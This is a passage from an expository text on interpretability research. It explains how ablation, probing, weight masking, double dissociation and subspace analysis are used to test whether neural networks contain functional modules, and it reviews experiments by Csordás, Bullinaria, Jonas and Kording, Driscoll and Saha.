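When a unit's activity is replaced with a fixed value, accuracy may fall because of the value chosen rather than the loss of information. Suppose a unit's activity always lies between 5 and 6, and the next unit's threshold cancels out the 5. The difference between 5 and 6 may hardly affect the answer, but setting the activity to 0 pushes the next unit far outside its usual range and can ruin every answer. Replacing the activity with its average, 5.5, would do little harm. But an average can also be a value the unit almost never takes.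 In Clune and colleagues' networks, the activity of the switch-like units is mostly close to −1 or 1, so a unit that is on half the time has an average of about 0.

A safer replacement is the activity that the same part produced for another input, as in He and colleagues' experiment on running parity. This is a stronger test than plain ablation because one can predict the particular answer the network should give. In the parity task, damage alone would produce that answer only about half the time. However, the replacement activity may clash with the rest of the network's activity, which comes from a different input.

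The kind of damage can also matter. Modellers have simulated damage by removing units or connections, shrinking weights, and adding noise to weights or activity (Guest, Caso and Cooper, 2020, *On Simulating Neural Damage in Connectionist Networks*). They have often assumed that these methods all affect behaviour in the same way, but some explanations of human disorders require the effects to differ.

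Ablation can also miss a part that the network normally uses, because a backup takes over when that part is removed. If ablating some units doesn't reduce performance, we know only that the network can do without them while everything else still works. Testing parts in combination would reveal the backup, but a network with 1,000 hidden units has 499,500 pairs to test, and a backup may involve more than two units. Information can also lie in directions of activity that many units share, which is why Saha and colleagues ablated subspaces.

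### Reading information from activity

To probe a part, a researcher runs the network on many inputs, records the part's activity, and trains a small classifier to predict some variable from that activity. If the classifier does well on new inputs, the activity contains information about the variable.

However, a powerful probe can compute the answer itself, even if the network hasn't. In the retina task with odd-numbered objects, the left half holds an object when an odd number of its four pixels are on. A probe with its own hidden layer can learn this rule from the raw pixels. A linear probe, which only compares a weighted sum with a threshold, can classify at most 11 of the 16 left-hand patterns correctly from the raw pixels. If a linear probe on a hidden layer classifies all 16 correctly, the network must have computed part of the rule by that layer.

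A linear probe can read many variables from a wide enough layer of units with random weights, so a successful probe doesn't show that training made the variable readable. The result therefore needs to be compared with that of the same kind of probe on an untrained copy of the network.

A network can also carry information that it doesn't use. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied the methods of neuroscience to a simulation of the MOS 6502, the processor of several early home computers. The activity of some transistors varied strongly with the brightness of the pixel most recently drawn. Engineers know exactly how this chip works, and the five transistors they present as examples have no direct role in setting brightness. The relationship probably arose because the transistors were more active at some stages of a game than at others. A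 probe would still have read brightness from them. To check whether a network uses the information a probe reads, one can change the activity along the probe's direction and see whether the output changes to match.

### Keeping only the weights that a task needs

In *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) developed a method for finding functional modules among weights instead of units. They argue that a unit can simply carry signals, like a wire, so several computations can share it even when each uses different weights.

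They first train a network on the whole task and freeze its weights. They then choose a subtask and learn which weights to keep for it. Each weight *w<sub>i</sub>* gets a switch *b<sub>i</sub>*, which is 1 if the weight stays and 0 if it goes, and a number *l<sub>i</sub>* that sets the odds:

$$w_i' = b_i w_i, \qquad P(b_i = 1) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-l_i}}.$$

At the start, every weight has a 90% chance of staying. In each training step the method draws random switches, runs the network on examples of the subtask, and adjusts the numbers *l<sub>i</sub>* by gradient descent to reduce

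$$\text{error on the subtask} + \alpha \sum_i l_i .$$

The second term lowers each weight's chance of staying unless the subtask needs that weight. A switch jumps between 0 and 1, so it has no useful slope, and the method uses the slope of a smooth approximation instead. At the end, the method keeps the weights whose chance of staying is above one half. Each switch can only keep or remove a weight, because rescaling weights could change what the network computes.

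If α is too small, the mask keeps weights that do nothing, and if it is too large, the mask deletes weights that the subtask needs. Csordás and colleagues chose α by training a mask on the whole task, raising α until accuracy began to fall, and then lowering it slightly.

The mask shows which weights are enough for the subtask. To test whether those weights are also necessary, Csordás and colleagues inverted the mask, deleting the weights it had kept and restoring the others.

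The method's main weakness is that choosing which weights to keep is a form of training, so it could create a module instead of finding one. Even 20 weights have about a million subsets, and one of them may perform a task that the original network never learned. Csordás and colleagues acknowledge that earlier researchers had obtained useful performance from networks with random, frozen weights just by training a mask.

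To check for this, they applied the masks to only half of each network's layers. If masking had changed the computation, the masked layers should no longer have worked with the unmasked ones. Accuracy fell only a little in almost all cases. The exception was a very large network with its early layers masked, but a smaller network on the same task did not have this problem.

A sub-network that is enough to perform a task also isn't necessarily the only one that can. Méloux and colleagues' parity network, for example, contained many perfect sub-networks. In larger networks, the masks can be more consistent. When Csordás and colleagues trained two masks for the same pair of image classes, 93% of the weights kept by at least one mask were kept by both.

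### Damage that separates two tasks

A part that is needed for one task might be needed for every task, so researchers have to compare at least two tasks. The rules for such comparisons come from neuropsychology, the study of people with brain damage. *Double Dissociation* (Davies, 2010) describes how Hans-Lukas Teuber set out the problem in 1955. Damage to the brain's temporal lobes can impair the ability to tell things apart by sight but not by touch. This is a single dissociation, and it might mean only that the visual task is more vulnerable to damage. Teuber therefore also looked for damage elsewhere that impaired the ability to tell things apart by touch but not by sight.

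A single dissociation is weak evidence that two tasks rely on separate modules. *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network* (Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson, 2024) gives the example of someone with a bad knee, who may walk normally but be unable to run. Both activities depend on the knee, but walking demands less of it.

The accuracies below are invented. Each row shows how lesions A and B might affect accuracy on two tasks that an intact network performs perfectly.

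| Pattern | Task 1 after A | Task 2 after A | Task 1 after B | Task 2 after B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single dissociation | 60% | 95% | 10% | 70% |
| Weak double dissociation | 70% | 90% | 45% | 20% |
| Strong double dissociation | 20% | 95% | 95% | 20% |

In the single dissociation, both lesions harm task 1 more than task 2. This could happen if the two tasks rely on exactly the same units and task 1 is harder.

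In a weak double dissociation, lesion A harms task 1 more than task 2, lesion B harms task 2 more than task 1, and both tasks are worse after B than after A. This pattern may arise because B destroyed more of a single resource that both tasks share, rather than because the network has two separate parts. Task 1 would then decline steadily as the resource shrank, while task 2 would change little at first and later collapse. Bullinaria (2005), in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, calls this a resource artefact.

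The strong double dissociation rules out that explanation. Suppose both tasks used one resource and losing more of it never helped either task. Task 1 is worse after A than after B, so A must have destroyed more of the resource. But task 2 is worse after B than after A, so B must have destroyed more, which is a contradiction.

Bullinaria's simulations show that single dissociations can easily arise without specialised parts. He trained a network with 100 hidden units on 200 regular items, which followed consistent rules, and 20 irregular items, which had random answers. The network learned the regular items sooner, because training on one regular item also adjusted the weights in the right direction for the others. When the two kinds were equally frequent, the damaged network lost the irregular items first.

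This happens because some items are closer to an error than others. An output unit in this network counts as correctly on if its total input is above 2.2. Suppose the total is 8 for a regular item and 4 for an irregular one. Damage that halves both totals leaves 4 and 2, so only the irregular item fails, even though no part of the network specialised in either kind.

Very small networks can produce misleading double dissociations as well. If one connection contributes a large share of a unit's total input, removing it can flip the network's answers for an arbitrary set of items. Bullinaria found that such effects disappeared only when the network had tens or hundreds of times as many hidden units as the task required. Ablation studies of toy tasks such as the retina task may therefore be misleading, since researchers often use very small networks for them.

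### Double dissociations without modules

A stronger objection is that even a genuine double dissociation need not reveal a separate module for each task. In *Double dissociation without modularity*, Plaut (1995) examined a network that reads words aloud through their meanings. A word's spelling activates a set of meaning units, which stand for features such as "made of wood", and the network then produces a pronunciation from these units. Extra "clean-up" units exchange signals with the meaning units and shift a slightly wrong meaning towards a correct one.

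Removing connections near the spelling end mainly harmed the reading of abstract words, and removing connections to the clean-up units mainly harmed the reading of concrete words. Two patients had shown a similar contrast. One could read 55% of abstract words and 36% of concrete words, while the other could read 13% of abstract words and 67% of concrete words. The network had no separate module for either kind of word, though a researcher who knew only these results might infer one for each. Concrete words had more features of meaning, so the clean-up units could do more to repair them, while abstract words relied more on the direct connections.

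Bullinaria replies that the two damaged places did contribute differently to the two kinds of word, so the disagreement is mostly about what to call a module. That seems right for this network, but it also means that a double dissociation can locate two different parts without showing what they do. The clean-up units repaired meanings, which is a different job from reading concrete words.

Malharin and colleagues partly addressed this reply by using a simpler network, with only spelling units and meaning units. They trained ten versions on 80 words, made ten copies of each, and deleted between 10% and 80% of one set of connections at random. Damage to the connections from spelling to meaning harmed abstract words more in most copies, but at every level of damage some copies had more trouble with concrete words. Damage to the same set of connections therefore produced both patterns.

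However, these results depend on picking out individual cases. Malharin and colleagues counted any copy whose errors were larger for one kind of word, even if the difference was small. Among 100 randomly damaged copies, some will usually do worse on one kind and some on the other. Similarly, in *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*, Juola and Plunkett found apparent double dissociations in a network with a single mechanism and attributed them to the two tails of a bell curve.

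This is a serious problem for studies of single patients, but less so for artificial networks, because a researcher can repeat a lesion many times and compare the averages. In Malharin and colleagues' networks, the averages still differed. Damage to the connections between spelling and meaning mostly affected abstract words, while damage to the connections among meaning units affected concrete ones. Malharin and colleagues regard this as a division of labour and a partial form of modularity.

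Even after averaging, a double dissociation can appear in a network without separate modules. Bullinaria produced a strong one in a fully distributed network by making irregular items about 30 times as frequent as regular ones, so that frequency protected the irregular items about as well as regularity protected the others. Small lesions mostly harmed the regular items and large lesions mostly harmed the irregular ones, and removing units had somewhat different effects from removing connections. He obtained the double dissociation by choosing a suitable amount of each kind of damage. A fair comparison should therefore use the same kind of lesion in both places and test several sizes.

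Davies defends double dissociation as evidence for the best available explanation, not as proof. On this view, other explanations weaken the case for modules only if they fit all the evidence about as well. Chater is more sceptical and argues that double dissociation isn't a generally reliable way to uncover the structure of a mind, so researchers have to judge each case alongside other evidence. For neural networks, the two views lead to much the same practice. A double dissociation is a good reason to look for two parts, but the researcher still has to find out what each part computes.

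### The Donkey Kong transistor

Jonas and Kording tested this kind of reasoning on a system engineers understand completely. They ran three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, on their simulated chip. They then disabled its 3,510 transistors one at a time by forcing each to stay on, and checked whether the chip could still draw the first frame of each game.

| Effect of disabling one transistor | Number of transistors |
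|---|---|
| No game affected | 1,565 |
| One game fails | 186 |
| Two games fail | 200 |
| All three games fail | 1,560 |

If one transistor in a chip is necessary only for Donkey Kong and another only for Space Invaders, the two show a perfect double dissociation, even though neither was designed for a particular game. The lesions are precise, the chip behaves the same way every time, and the result is all or nothing, so neither chance nor a shared resource can explain the dissociation. The transistors belong to general circuits, such as those that add numbers, and a game fails if it happens to need something the damaged circuit can no longer do.

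The problem is that the tasks are games, which are natural units for players, whereas the chip's parts perform operations that many games combine in different ways. A fourth game might easily fail without the "Donkey Kong" transistor, so a test on three games can't show that little else depends on it. Jonas and Kording suggest that the lesions would have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single mathematical operation. Likewise, ablating part of a neural network can test whether that part matches a proposed subtask, but it can't show that the researcher has proposed the right subtasks.

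### One task module, two network modules

Csordás and colleagues avoided part of this problem by building tasks from known operations. They checked whether a network specialises, meaning that it uses different weights for different functions, and whether it reuses modules, meaning that it uses the same weights whenever it performs the same function.

One experiment tested for specialisation by training networks to both add and multiply pairs of two-digit numbers, keeping the last two digits of the result. Both operations used the same input and output units, and an extra input selected the operation. With the mask for addition, the networks added perfectly but got almost no multiplications right. The mask for multiplication had the reverse effect. The two masks overlapped most in the input and output layers and less in the layers between.

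The inverted masks showed that the separation was limited. In a feedforward network, deleting the weights in the addition mask reduced addition to 13% and multiplication to 69%. Deleting the multiplication weights reduced multiplication to 17% and addition to 20%. Multiplication used 3.8 times as many weights, so part of the drop in addition may be due to the number of weights deleted. In an LSTM, a network that processes its input in steps and uses gates to control what it remembers, deleting either set of weights left both operations at 6% or less. The LSTM thus had enough weights for each operation but no cleanly separate part for either.

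To test for reuse, Csordás and colleagues gave networks four numbers, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, and asked for two sums, *a* + *b* and *c* + *d*. Each pair had its own input and output units. A feedforward network can't use the same units for two different sums at the same moment, so they gave it one pair at a time. They tested the LSTM both with one pair at a time and with both pairs together, because it had several steps and could in principle have used one adder twice. The table shows the results, with the LSTM receiving both pairs together. Guessing would be right 1% of the time.

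| Deleted weights | LSTM, pair 1 | LSTM, pair 2 | Feedforward, pair 1 | Feedforward, pair 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Those for pair 1 | 2% | 100% | 20% | 94% |
| Those for pair 2 | 99% | 2% | 92% | 21% |
| Those for pair 1, hidden layers only | 16% | 97% | 7% | 62% |
| Those for pair 2, hidden layers only | 99% | 16% | 63% | 8% |

The LSTM showed a nearly perfect double dissociation between two instances of addition, so it had learned the operation twice, in separate weights. Giving it one pair of numbers at a time made little difference.

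The low figures in the second and third rows are partly trivial, because deleting pair 1's weights also cuts the connections to its own inputs and outputs. The other pair's survival is more informative, because it shows that the two sums did not depend on a shared adder. The tests in the last two rows address the problem of cut connections more directly by keeping all the input and output weights that the whole task needed. The LSTM's two sums could still be separated in these tests, but the separation was less clean in the feedforward network, where deleting one pair's hidden weights reduced the other pair to just over 60%.

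In another test, Csordás and colleagues left the input and output layers intact and deleted only the hidden weights in one pair's mask. Accuracy stayed at around 90% on both pairs. The weights in the mask were enough to compute the sum, but with all the input and output connections available, other weights could act as a backup and get most sums right. A researcher who ablated only the mask's hidden weights might have concluded that they had little to do with addition.

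To check whether the method can detect reuse, Csordás and colleagues edited a trained feedforward network by copying the input and output weights of one pair to the other. This removed any difference between the two pairs in the hidden layers, which then had to process both in the same way. The masks overlapped almost completely in those layers, so the method does find shared weights when they exist.

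Whether the network's modules match the task's depends on what we count as a task module. If a module is an operation, the double-addition task has one, and the network has two modules for it. If a module is a node in a function graph, the two sums are separate nodes with different inputs, and the match is one to one. Under the first definition, a comparison that pairs each task module with a single network module would report a mismatch, even though each network module has a clear role. Researchers using that definition should state in advance that the network may contain several copies of one task module.

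Csordás and colleagues attribute the duplication to the difficulty of routing. To reuse an adder, a network must bring both pairs into the same internal format and then send each result to the right output. Ordinary weights move and transform information at the same time, so learning to move it unchanged is hard. Learning a second adder may be easier, and the copy doesn't increase the error on the training examples. Weight sharing depended more on where the inputs and outputs were than on what the network had to compute. Addition and multiplication with the same inputs and outputs shared more weights than two additions with different ones.

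The pattern continued on other tasks. In one experiment, a network learned to classify handwritten digits whose pixels had been shuffled, with a new shuffle for each of 11 tasks. The network got a new first layer for each task, which could have undone the shuffle and let the later layers be reused. But less than 20% of the weights were shared while the network had spare capacity, and sharing increased only as that capacity ran out. When each new mask started with a strong bias toward old weights, the later layers shared much more. The later layers could therefore be reused, but training didn't lead to this much reuse without the added bias.

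They also tested networks that translate commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. The networks had learned all the commands, but the researchers trained the masks on examples in which "jump" appeared only by itself, while other verbs appeared in combinations. If one part of the network handled "twice" for every verb, masks trained on these examples should have kept that part. But the masked networks did much worse on combinations with "jump". In the LSTM, the mask had deleted almost half of the output-layer weights for the jump action. The clearest change was in the output layer, so earlier layers may have shared more across verbs than the accuracy suggests.

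Networks that classify photographs also had weights for particular classes. Csordás and colleagues trained masks on nine of ten classes and left the output layer intact. Accuracy on the missing class fell by 40 to 60 percentage points in a small network and by almost 100 in a much deeper one, while accuracy on the other classes fell little. Without the weights for aeroplanes, the small network often classified aeroplanes as birds or ships, probably because all three tend to appear against a blue background.

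### Do weight clusters have functions?

Masking finds the weights that perform a chosen subtask, but clustering only groups parts of the network, so a researcher still has to test whether the clusters do anything distinctive. In *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021) devised tests that don't require naming the subtasks first. They divided image classifiers into 16 or 32 clusters, using either the weights or the correlations between units' activity, and split each cluster by layer. They then compared each group with 19 random groups of the same size from the same layer.

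They called a group important if ablating it lowered the network's accuracy more than ablating the random groups did. To combine the results for *n* groups, they computed

$$-\frac1n \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p_i$$

where *p<sub>i</sub>* is a group's rank on a scale from 0 to 1, with low values for the most important. This Fisher statistic averages 0.98 if clusters are no different from random groups. They also computed an effect measure, which is above 1 if the average cluster is more important than random groups and below 1 if it is less important. The table shows the results for clusters found from the weights of the whole network.

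| Network | Fisher statistic | Effect measure |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, digits | 2.13 | 1.12 |
| Convolutional, digits | 1.29 | 0.84 |
| VGG, small photographs | 1.50 | 0.68 |
| VGG-16, large photographs | 2.54 | 1.21 |
| ResNet18, large photographs | 1.42 | 0.93 |

The Fisher statistic is above 0.98 in every row, but the average cluster is less important than random groups in three of the five networks. This is possible because the Fisher statistic gives most weight to the top ranks. A cluster more important than all 19 random groups adds 3.69 to the sum, while one less important than all of them adds only 0.03. If half the clusters ranked first and half ranked last, the statistic would be 1.86. Clustering therefore finds some unusually important groups, but a cluster picked at random may well be unimportant.

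Hod and colleagues also tested whether the units in a group had something in common, which they called coherence. In one test, they checked whether ablating a group harmed some classes much more than others. On average, clusters did worse than random groups on this test in every network. In another test, they generated an image that excited all the units in a group as strongly as possible. Clusters scored higher than random groups in 16 of 20 comparisons, usually by a modest amount, which suggests that their units tend to respond to related visual features.

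Units can score well on that test merely because they are copies of each other, and clustering would tend to group copies together. Hod and colleagues doubt that copying fully explains the results, since clusters based on activity should contain more copies than clusters based on weights, but they weren't consistently more important or coherent. In the VGG network for small photographs, though, the activity-based clusters scored much higher on the image test than the weight-based ones, as we would expect if copying played a part.

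Networks without class-specific clusters may still have class-specific parts. Csordás and colleagues found such parts among the weights of similar networks. Specialisation by class probably exists but doesn't follow the boundaries between clusters of units, so an analyst who tested only the clusters would miss it.

Hod and colleagues also studied a task whose parts are known, adding two digits shown side by side. They clustered the first layer and mapped which pixels each cluster's activity followed. Almost every cluster responded mainly to one half of the image, and random groups did so less clearly. Filan and colleagues' similar experiment lacked this comparison with random groups. The result supports a match between clusters and digits at the input side, but it is only an illustration. The maps show which pixels a cluster responds to but not whether it recognises the digit, and the researchers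 didn't ablate the clusters to see whether the network lost one digit and kept the other.

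## Must a module be a group of units?

Weight clustering and most ablation experiments assume that a module is a group of units. The imaginary retina network with the units *u*<sub>1</sub> = *L* + *R* and *u*<sub>2</sub> = *L* − *R* has no such groups, because each unit mixes the left answer, *L*, with the right answer, *R*. But if we turn the axes that describe its activity by 45 degrees, we get the coordinates

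$$z_1 = \frac{u_1+u_2}{\sqrt2} = \sqrt2\,L, \qquad z_2 = \frac{u_2-u_1}{\sqrt2} = -\sqrt2\,R,$$

each of which depends on only one answer. The network doesn't match its task if we look for modules among the units, but it matches perfectly if we look among directions of activity.

Rotating the axes doesn't always separate the modules. Suppose the units hold *L* and *L* + *R*, and the next layer finds *R* by subtracting the first from the second. Changing *L* changes both units and changing *R* changes only one, so the two directions are 45 degrees apart instead of 90. However we rotate the axes, at least one of the two coordinates can't be deleted without disturbing the answer we meant to preserve. The coordinates *u*<sub>1</sub> and *u*<sub>2</sub> − *u*<sub>1</sub> avoid this, but switching to them stretches some directions and shrinks others. Whether this network has modules therefore depends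 on whether we allow such stretching.

### Task variance

This question became important in research on recurrent networks that perform many tasks. In 2019, neuroscientists trained such networks on 20 tasks, such as remembering a direction or choosing the stronger of two stimuli, and introduced a measure called task variance. To compute it, one runs the network without noise on all the stimuli of a task and takes the variance of a unit's activity across them. A high value means that the unit carries information about the stimulus during that task. The fractional task variance compares two tasks, *A* and *B*:

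$$\mathrm{FTV} = \frac{\mathrm{Var}_A - \mathrm{Var}_B}{\mathrm{Var}_A + \mathrm{Var}_B}.$$

The measure is 1 for a unit that varies only in task *A*, −1 for one that varies only in task *B*, and 0 for one that varies equally in both. A value of 0.5 means that the variance is three times as large in *A* as in *B*.

Most networks whose units could not have negative activity formed clusters of units that served particular groups of tasks. Networks of tanh units, whose activity ranges from −1 to 1, mostly did not. The researchers concluded that networks without clusters might instead need an analysis that considers the activity of all the units together.

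The sum-and-difference network shows why. If only *L* varies in task *A* and only *R* varies in task *B*, each unit varies equally in both tasks and has a fractional task variance of 0. The rotated coordinates have fractional task variances of 1 and −1.

### Shared patterns of activity

In *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024) studied networks that performed 15 similar tasks. They divided each task into periods, such as seeing a stimulus, remembering it and responding, and computed task variance separately for each period. Periods with similar demands tended to use the same units, even across different tasks. These similarities were stronger in trained networks than in untrained ones, so the inputs alone did not produce them.

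They then looked for what the tasks shared. A recurrent network's activity changes over time, except at certain points, called fixed points, where it stays the same. The networks remembered a direction by holding their activity at a particular position on a ring of fixed points. Driscoll and colleagues call such a reusable pattern a dynamical motif. Other motifs pushed activity away from a boundary between two categories or rotated a stored direction into a position where it affected the output.

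To check whether two tasks shared a motif, the researchers changed the input that specifies the network's task in about 20 small steps and followed the fixed points. If the relevant fixed point moved smoothly and kept its stability, they counted the motif as shared. The ring passed this test for a task that required moving in a remembered direction and one that required moving in the opposite direction. For some other pairs of tasks, the relevant fixed point jumped to a distant location. A jump is weaker evidence than a smooth path, because another route between the two inputs might have produced a smooth transition.

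Driscoll and colleagues' networks shared motifs even when they were nearly ten times larger and had no noise. Csordás and colleagues found instead that networks learned the same addition twice, but those two additions had separate inputs and outputs, while Driscoll and colleagues' tasks all used the same ones. Their networks could therefore reuse a memory without having to route information to a new place, the step Csordás and colleagues thought was hard to learn.

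Two experiments showed that the motifs matter for performance. In one, switching off a cluster of units harmed mainly the tasks that used its motif. In the other, networks learned one task that required reversing a direction and another that required remembering one. The researchers then trained only the weights of a single new input, and the networks learned to do both together about as quickly as networks that had practised all the other tasks. Networks that had never practised reversing learned the combined task more slowly. *Reusable modular architecture enables flexible cognitive operations* (Osako, Buschman and Sur, 2025) reports that mice similarly reuse subspaces of brain activity that specialise in processing stimuli and in maintaining memories.

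Driscoll and colleagues argue that tanh networks also have clusters, but not clusters of units. A network that performs many tasks benefits when patterns that might interfere with each other are at right angles. Two patterns are at right angles if multiplying their activities unit by unit and adding up the products gives zero. If no activity is negative, every product must be zero, so no unit is active in both patterns. Tanh units can have negative activity, so two patterns can be at right angles while sharing units, as (1, 1) and (1, −1) do. The evidence for clusters in tanh networks was indirect. The same task periods resembled each other in tanh networks as in the others, but the lesion experiments used a network whose units had only positive activity.

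### Units, rotations and linear maps

Saha and colleagues tested the idea by ablating subspaces. They multiply the activity *h* of a layer by a matrix *Q* and divide the result into three blocks:

$$Qh = [\,z_A,\; z_B,\; z_{\text{rest}}\,].$$

The block *z<sub>A</sub>* should support task *A*, *z<sub>B</sub>* should support task *B*, and the rest holds everything else. The matrix can be one of three kinds. A permutation only reorders the units, so each block is a group of units. An orthogonal matrix rotates the axes. An invertible linear map can also stretch and shear the activity, with a limit on how much more it can stretch one direction than another. The tests are nested, since every permutation is orthogonal and every orthogonal matrix is invertible.

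For recurrent networks, Saha and colleagues train *Q* so that a weighted sum of *z<sub>A</sub>* can produce the answers to task *A* and a weighted sum of *z<sub>B</sub>* can produce the answers to task *B*. They then run the network on 500 new trials of each task. At every time step they set one block to zero, convert the activity back to the original units and let the network continue. They measure the outcome with a double dissociation index:

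$$\mathrm{DDI} = \max\big(0,\; \min(s_A, s_B) - \max(c_A, c_B)\big).$$

Here *s<sub>A</sub>* is the drop in accuracy on task *A* after removing its own block, *z<sub>A</sub>*, and *c<sub>A</sub>* is the drop on the same task after removing *z<sub>B</sub>*, which should not affect it. For task *B*, *s<sub>B</sub>* and *c<sub>B</sub>* are defined the same way. The index subtracts the larger unintended drop from the smaller intended drop.

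One experiment used tanh networks that saw noisy evidence about both motion and colour and had to report whichever one a cue selected. Intact networks were right 87.2% of the time on each. Removing the motion block reduced accuracy to 50.8% for motion and 83.6% for colour. Removing the colour block reduced it to 84.6% for motion and 55.8% for colour. The intended falls are 0.364 and 0.314, and the larger collateral fall is 0.036, so these averages give an index of 0.278. Guessing would be right half the time, so the index could not be much above 0.37 unless damage made the network do worse than guessing.

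The main experiment used networks of 256 units trained on 11 tasks. Saha and colleagues compared tanh units with softplus units, whose activity is ln(1 + *e<sup>x</sup>*) for a total input *x* and so is always positive. They chose two tasks with little in common, responding in the direction opposite to a stimulus and reporting which of two stimuli is stronger. In the softplus network, 74% of units had a fractional task variance above 0.5 or below −0.5, compared with 30% in the tanh network. The table shows the dissociation index for each way of dividing the activity.

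| Parts removed | Softplus | Tanh |
|---|---|---|
| Units, ranked by fractional task variance | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Units, grouped by a trained permutation | 0.59 to 0.73 | 0.08 |
| Subspaces after a rotation | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Subspaces after a linear map | 0.70 | 0.47 |

The softplus network has modules by every test. The tanh network has almost none if modules must be groups of units, but has fairly clear ones if they can be subspaces. The index of 0.00 was negative before the formula replaced it with zero, because the collateral damage from removing units outweighed the intended effects.

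The exact values deserve less weight than the pattern. Linear maps include all rotations, so the best linear map can't score lower than the best rotation. With softplus, however, linear maps scored 0.70 and rotations 0.73, which shows that the search doesn't always find the best map. The tanh score of 0.47 is the highest across all the block sizes and stretching limits that Saha and colleagues tried, so it is probably somewhat too high.

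In the motion and colour task, neither units nor rotations gave an index much above zero at any block size, and only linear maps separated motion from colour. Saha and colleagues also found the single direction that best predicted the motion evidence and the one that best predicted the colour evidence. These directions were almost at right angles and predicted the evidence well, but removing either changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point, so the network did not depend on either one. It did depend on larger subspaces, of about 15 dimensions each, and on the rest of its activity, since removing everything outside the motion and colour blocks reduced accuracy to about 72% on both.

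### Images and sentences

Saha and colleagues also looked for subspaces in trained vision and language models. For images, they tried to separate content (the objects and their layout) from style (colours and textures). They made 640,000 training images by redrawing 800 photographs in each of 800 artistic styles. They then trained *Q* so that images with the same content were close together in one subspace and those with the same style were close together in the other.

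The test images combined each of 100 new photographs with each of 100 new styles, so every image shared its content with 99 others and its style with another 99. Saha and colleagues found each image's 99 nearest neighbours in both subspaces. For style, they divided the share of neighbours with the same style in the style subspace by that share in the content subspace. They did the reverse for content. A ratio of 1 means matches are equally common among the neighbours in both subspaces.

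For language, they tried to separate syntax from meaning. Another language model wrote sentences with the same grammatical template but different words, and paraphrases with the same meaning. The syntax test was to find the one sentence with the same template among 70 paraphrases, and the meaning test was the reverse. The score is the share of the correct subspace's success that is lost when using the other subspace instead. The table gives results for Swin-Base, an image model, and GPT-2 XL, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters.

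| Map | Style ratio | Content ratio | Syntax score | Meaning score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Rotation | 7.2 | 2.6 | 0.85 | 0.48 |
| Linear map | 16.1 | 5.3 | 0.95 | 0.79 |

Groups of units barely separated content from style and didn't separate syntax from meaning at all, while subspaces separated both pairs. The other vision models followed the same pattern, except the ResNet family, where even linear maps gave ratios below 1.3. The meaning scores may partly reflect shared vocabulary, since paraphrases often repeat words from the original. The syntax scores are harder to explain this way because sentences with the same template shared few words.

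These tests measure how the models arrange information, not whether they use it. Saha and colleagues did not remove the content subspace to see whether a model could still recognise objects, and they list such tests as a next step. The vision and language results are therefore more like probe results than ablation results, and are weaker evidence of functional modules than the results from recurrent networks.

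### Could a flexible map find modules anywhere?

A rotation of 256 units has 32,640 adjustable numbers, and a general linear map has 65,536. With that much freedom, a map might create a separation that the network doesn't use. If we also allowed nonlinear reversible transformations, we could give separate coordinates to any two variables that the activity determines, so every network that held both variables would count as modular.

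There is a good reason to stop at linear maps. The next layer starts by computing weighted sums, and

$$Wh = (WQ^{-1})(Qh),$$

so it can read the new coordinates directly if we adjust its weights to match. Undoing a nonlinear recoding would generally take additional units. The limit on stretching is also important. If one direction of activity is 10,000 times smaller than another, a linear map can enlarge it until the two look equally important, although the smaller one may have almost no effect on the next layer. Saha and colleagues found that a few of their maps for images did stretch directions this unequally, but the separation also appeared with much milder maps.

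As one control, they replaced each trained map in ten of the motion and colour networks with 100 random maps that stretched the activity by the same amounts but in different directions. The average index fell from 0.26 to 0.001. When they shuffled the correct answers and trained new maps, the average was 0.01. For Swin-Base, shuffling the content and style labels brought the ratios back to about 1. They also evaluated the maps on trials, images or sentences not used to train the maps.

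The random maps are a weak control, because a small random subspace is unlikely to contain much that either task needs. Shuffled answers are a better control, but they leave the map with nothing useful to learn. Two real tasks that overlap make a more informative test. Saha and colleagues tried to separate the task of choosing between two stimuli from a version with a delay between the stimuli, and from a version in which the network had to ignore a second set of stimuli. The highest index for any of these pairs was 0.05, even with the most favourable settings. They also failed to separate the exact content of an image of a handwritten digit from the digit it showed, as expected, since the content determines the digit. The method therefore doesn't find a double dissociation between every pair of tasks.

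But an index near zero doesn't show that a network lacks modules. Suppose a network had one perfect module for comparing stimuli and another for remembering them. The ordinary choice task needs only comparison, while the delayed choice task also needs memory. Removing the memory module would harm only the delayed task, but removing the comparison module would harm both tasks, so the index would be zero. A double dissociation between whole tasks can't reveal subtasks that the tasks share. Driscoll and colleagues divide tasks into periods, which suits these cases better.

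Other networks also separate some tasks more than others. In *A neural circuit framework for economic choice*, 20 networks learned five choice tasks. The networks used largely overlapping subspaces for four of the tasks. The fifth task required memory because it presented the options one after another, and the networks used a subspace for it that was nearly at right angles to the others.

Saha and colleagues did not test untrained networks, an omission that matters most for the image results. Style affects colours and textures, while content affects the layout of shapes, so even random weights might keep the two partly separate. We therefore can't tell how much of the separation comes from training. Ablation is less useful for testing a fully untrained recurrent network, because it has no accuracy to lose, but one could leave the recurrent weights random and train only the output weights.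 They also did not shuffle the labels for the networks with 11 tasks or for the language models. The controls on motion and colour networks, which also had 256 tanh units, make it unlikely that flexibility alone produced the 0.47, but they don't test this directly.

### What drives a unit and what it affects

Even if modules are groups of units, the units can be grouped in more than one way. Imagine a network that takes two digits and outputs whether their sum is at least 10 and whether both are odd. It has four hidden units, which hold the value of the left digit, the value of the right digit, whether the left digit is odd and whether the right digit is odd. If we group the units by which input drives them, the two units for the left digit form one module and the two for the right digit form another. If we group them by which output they affect, the two units that hold values form one module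 and the two that hold whether a digit is odd form another.

Lange et al. call these upstream and downstream similarity, and compared four measures:

- **Covariance** (upstream) is high when two units' activities rise and fall together, or in opposition, across inputs.
- **Input sensitivity** (upstream) is high when changing the same pixels changes both units.
- **Output sensitivity** (downstream) is high when changing either unit has a similar effect on the outputs.
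- **The loss Hessian** (downstream) is high when changing one unit alters how much a change in the other affects the network's error.

For output sensitivity, the similarity of units *i* and *j* is

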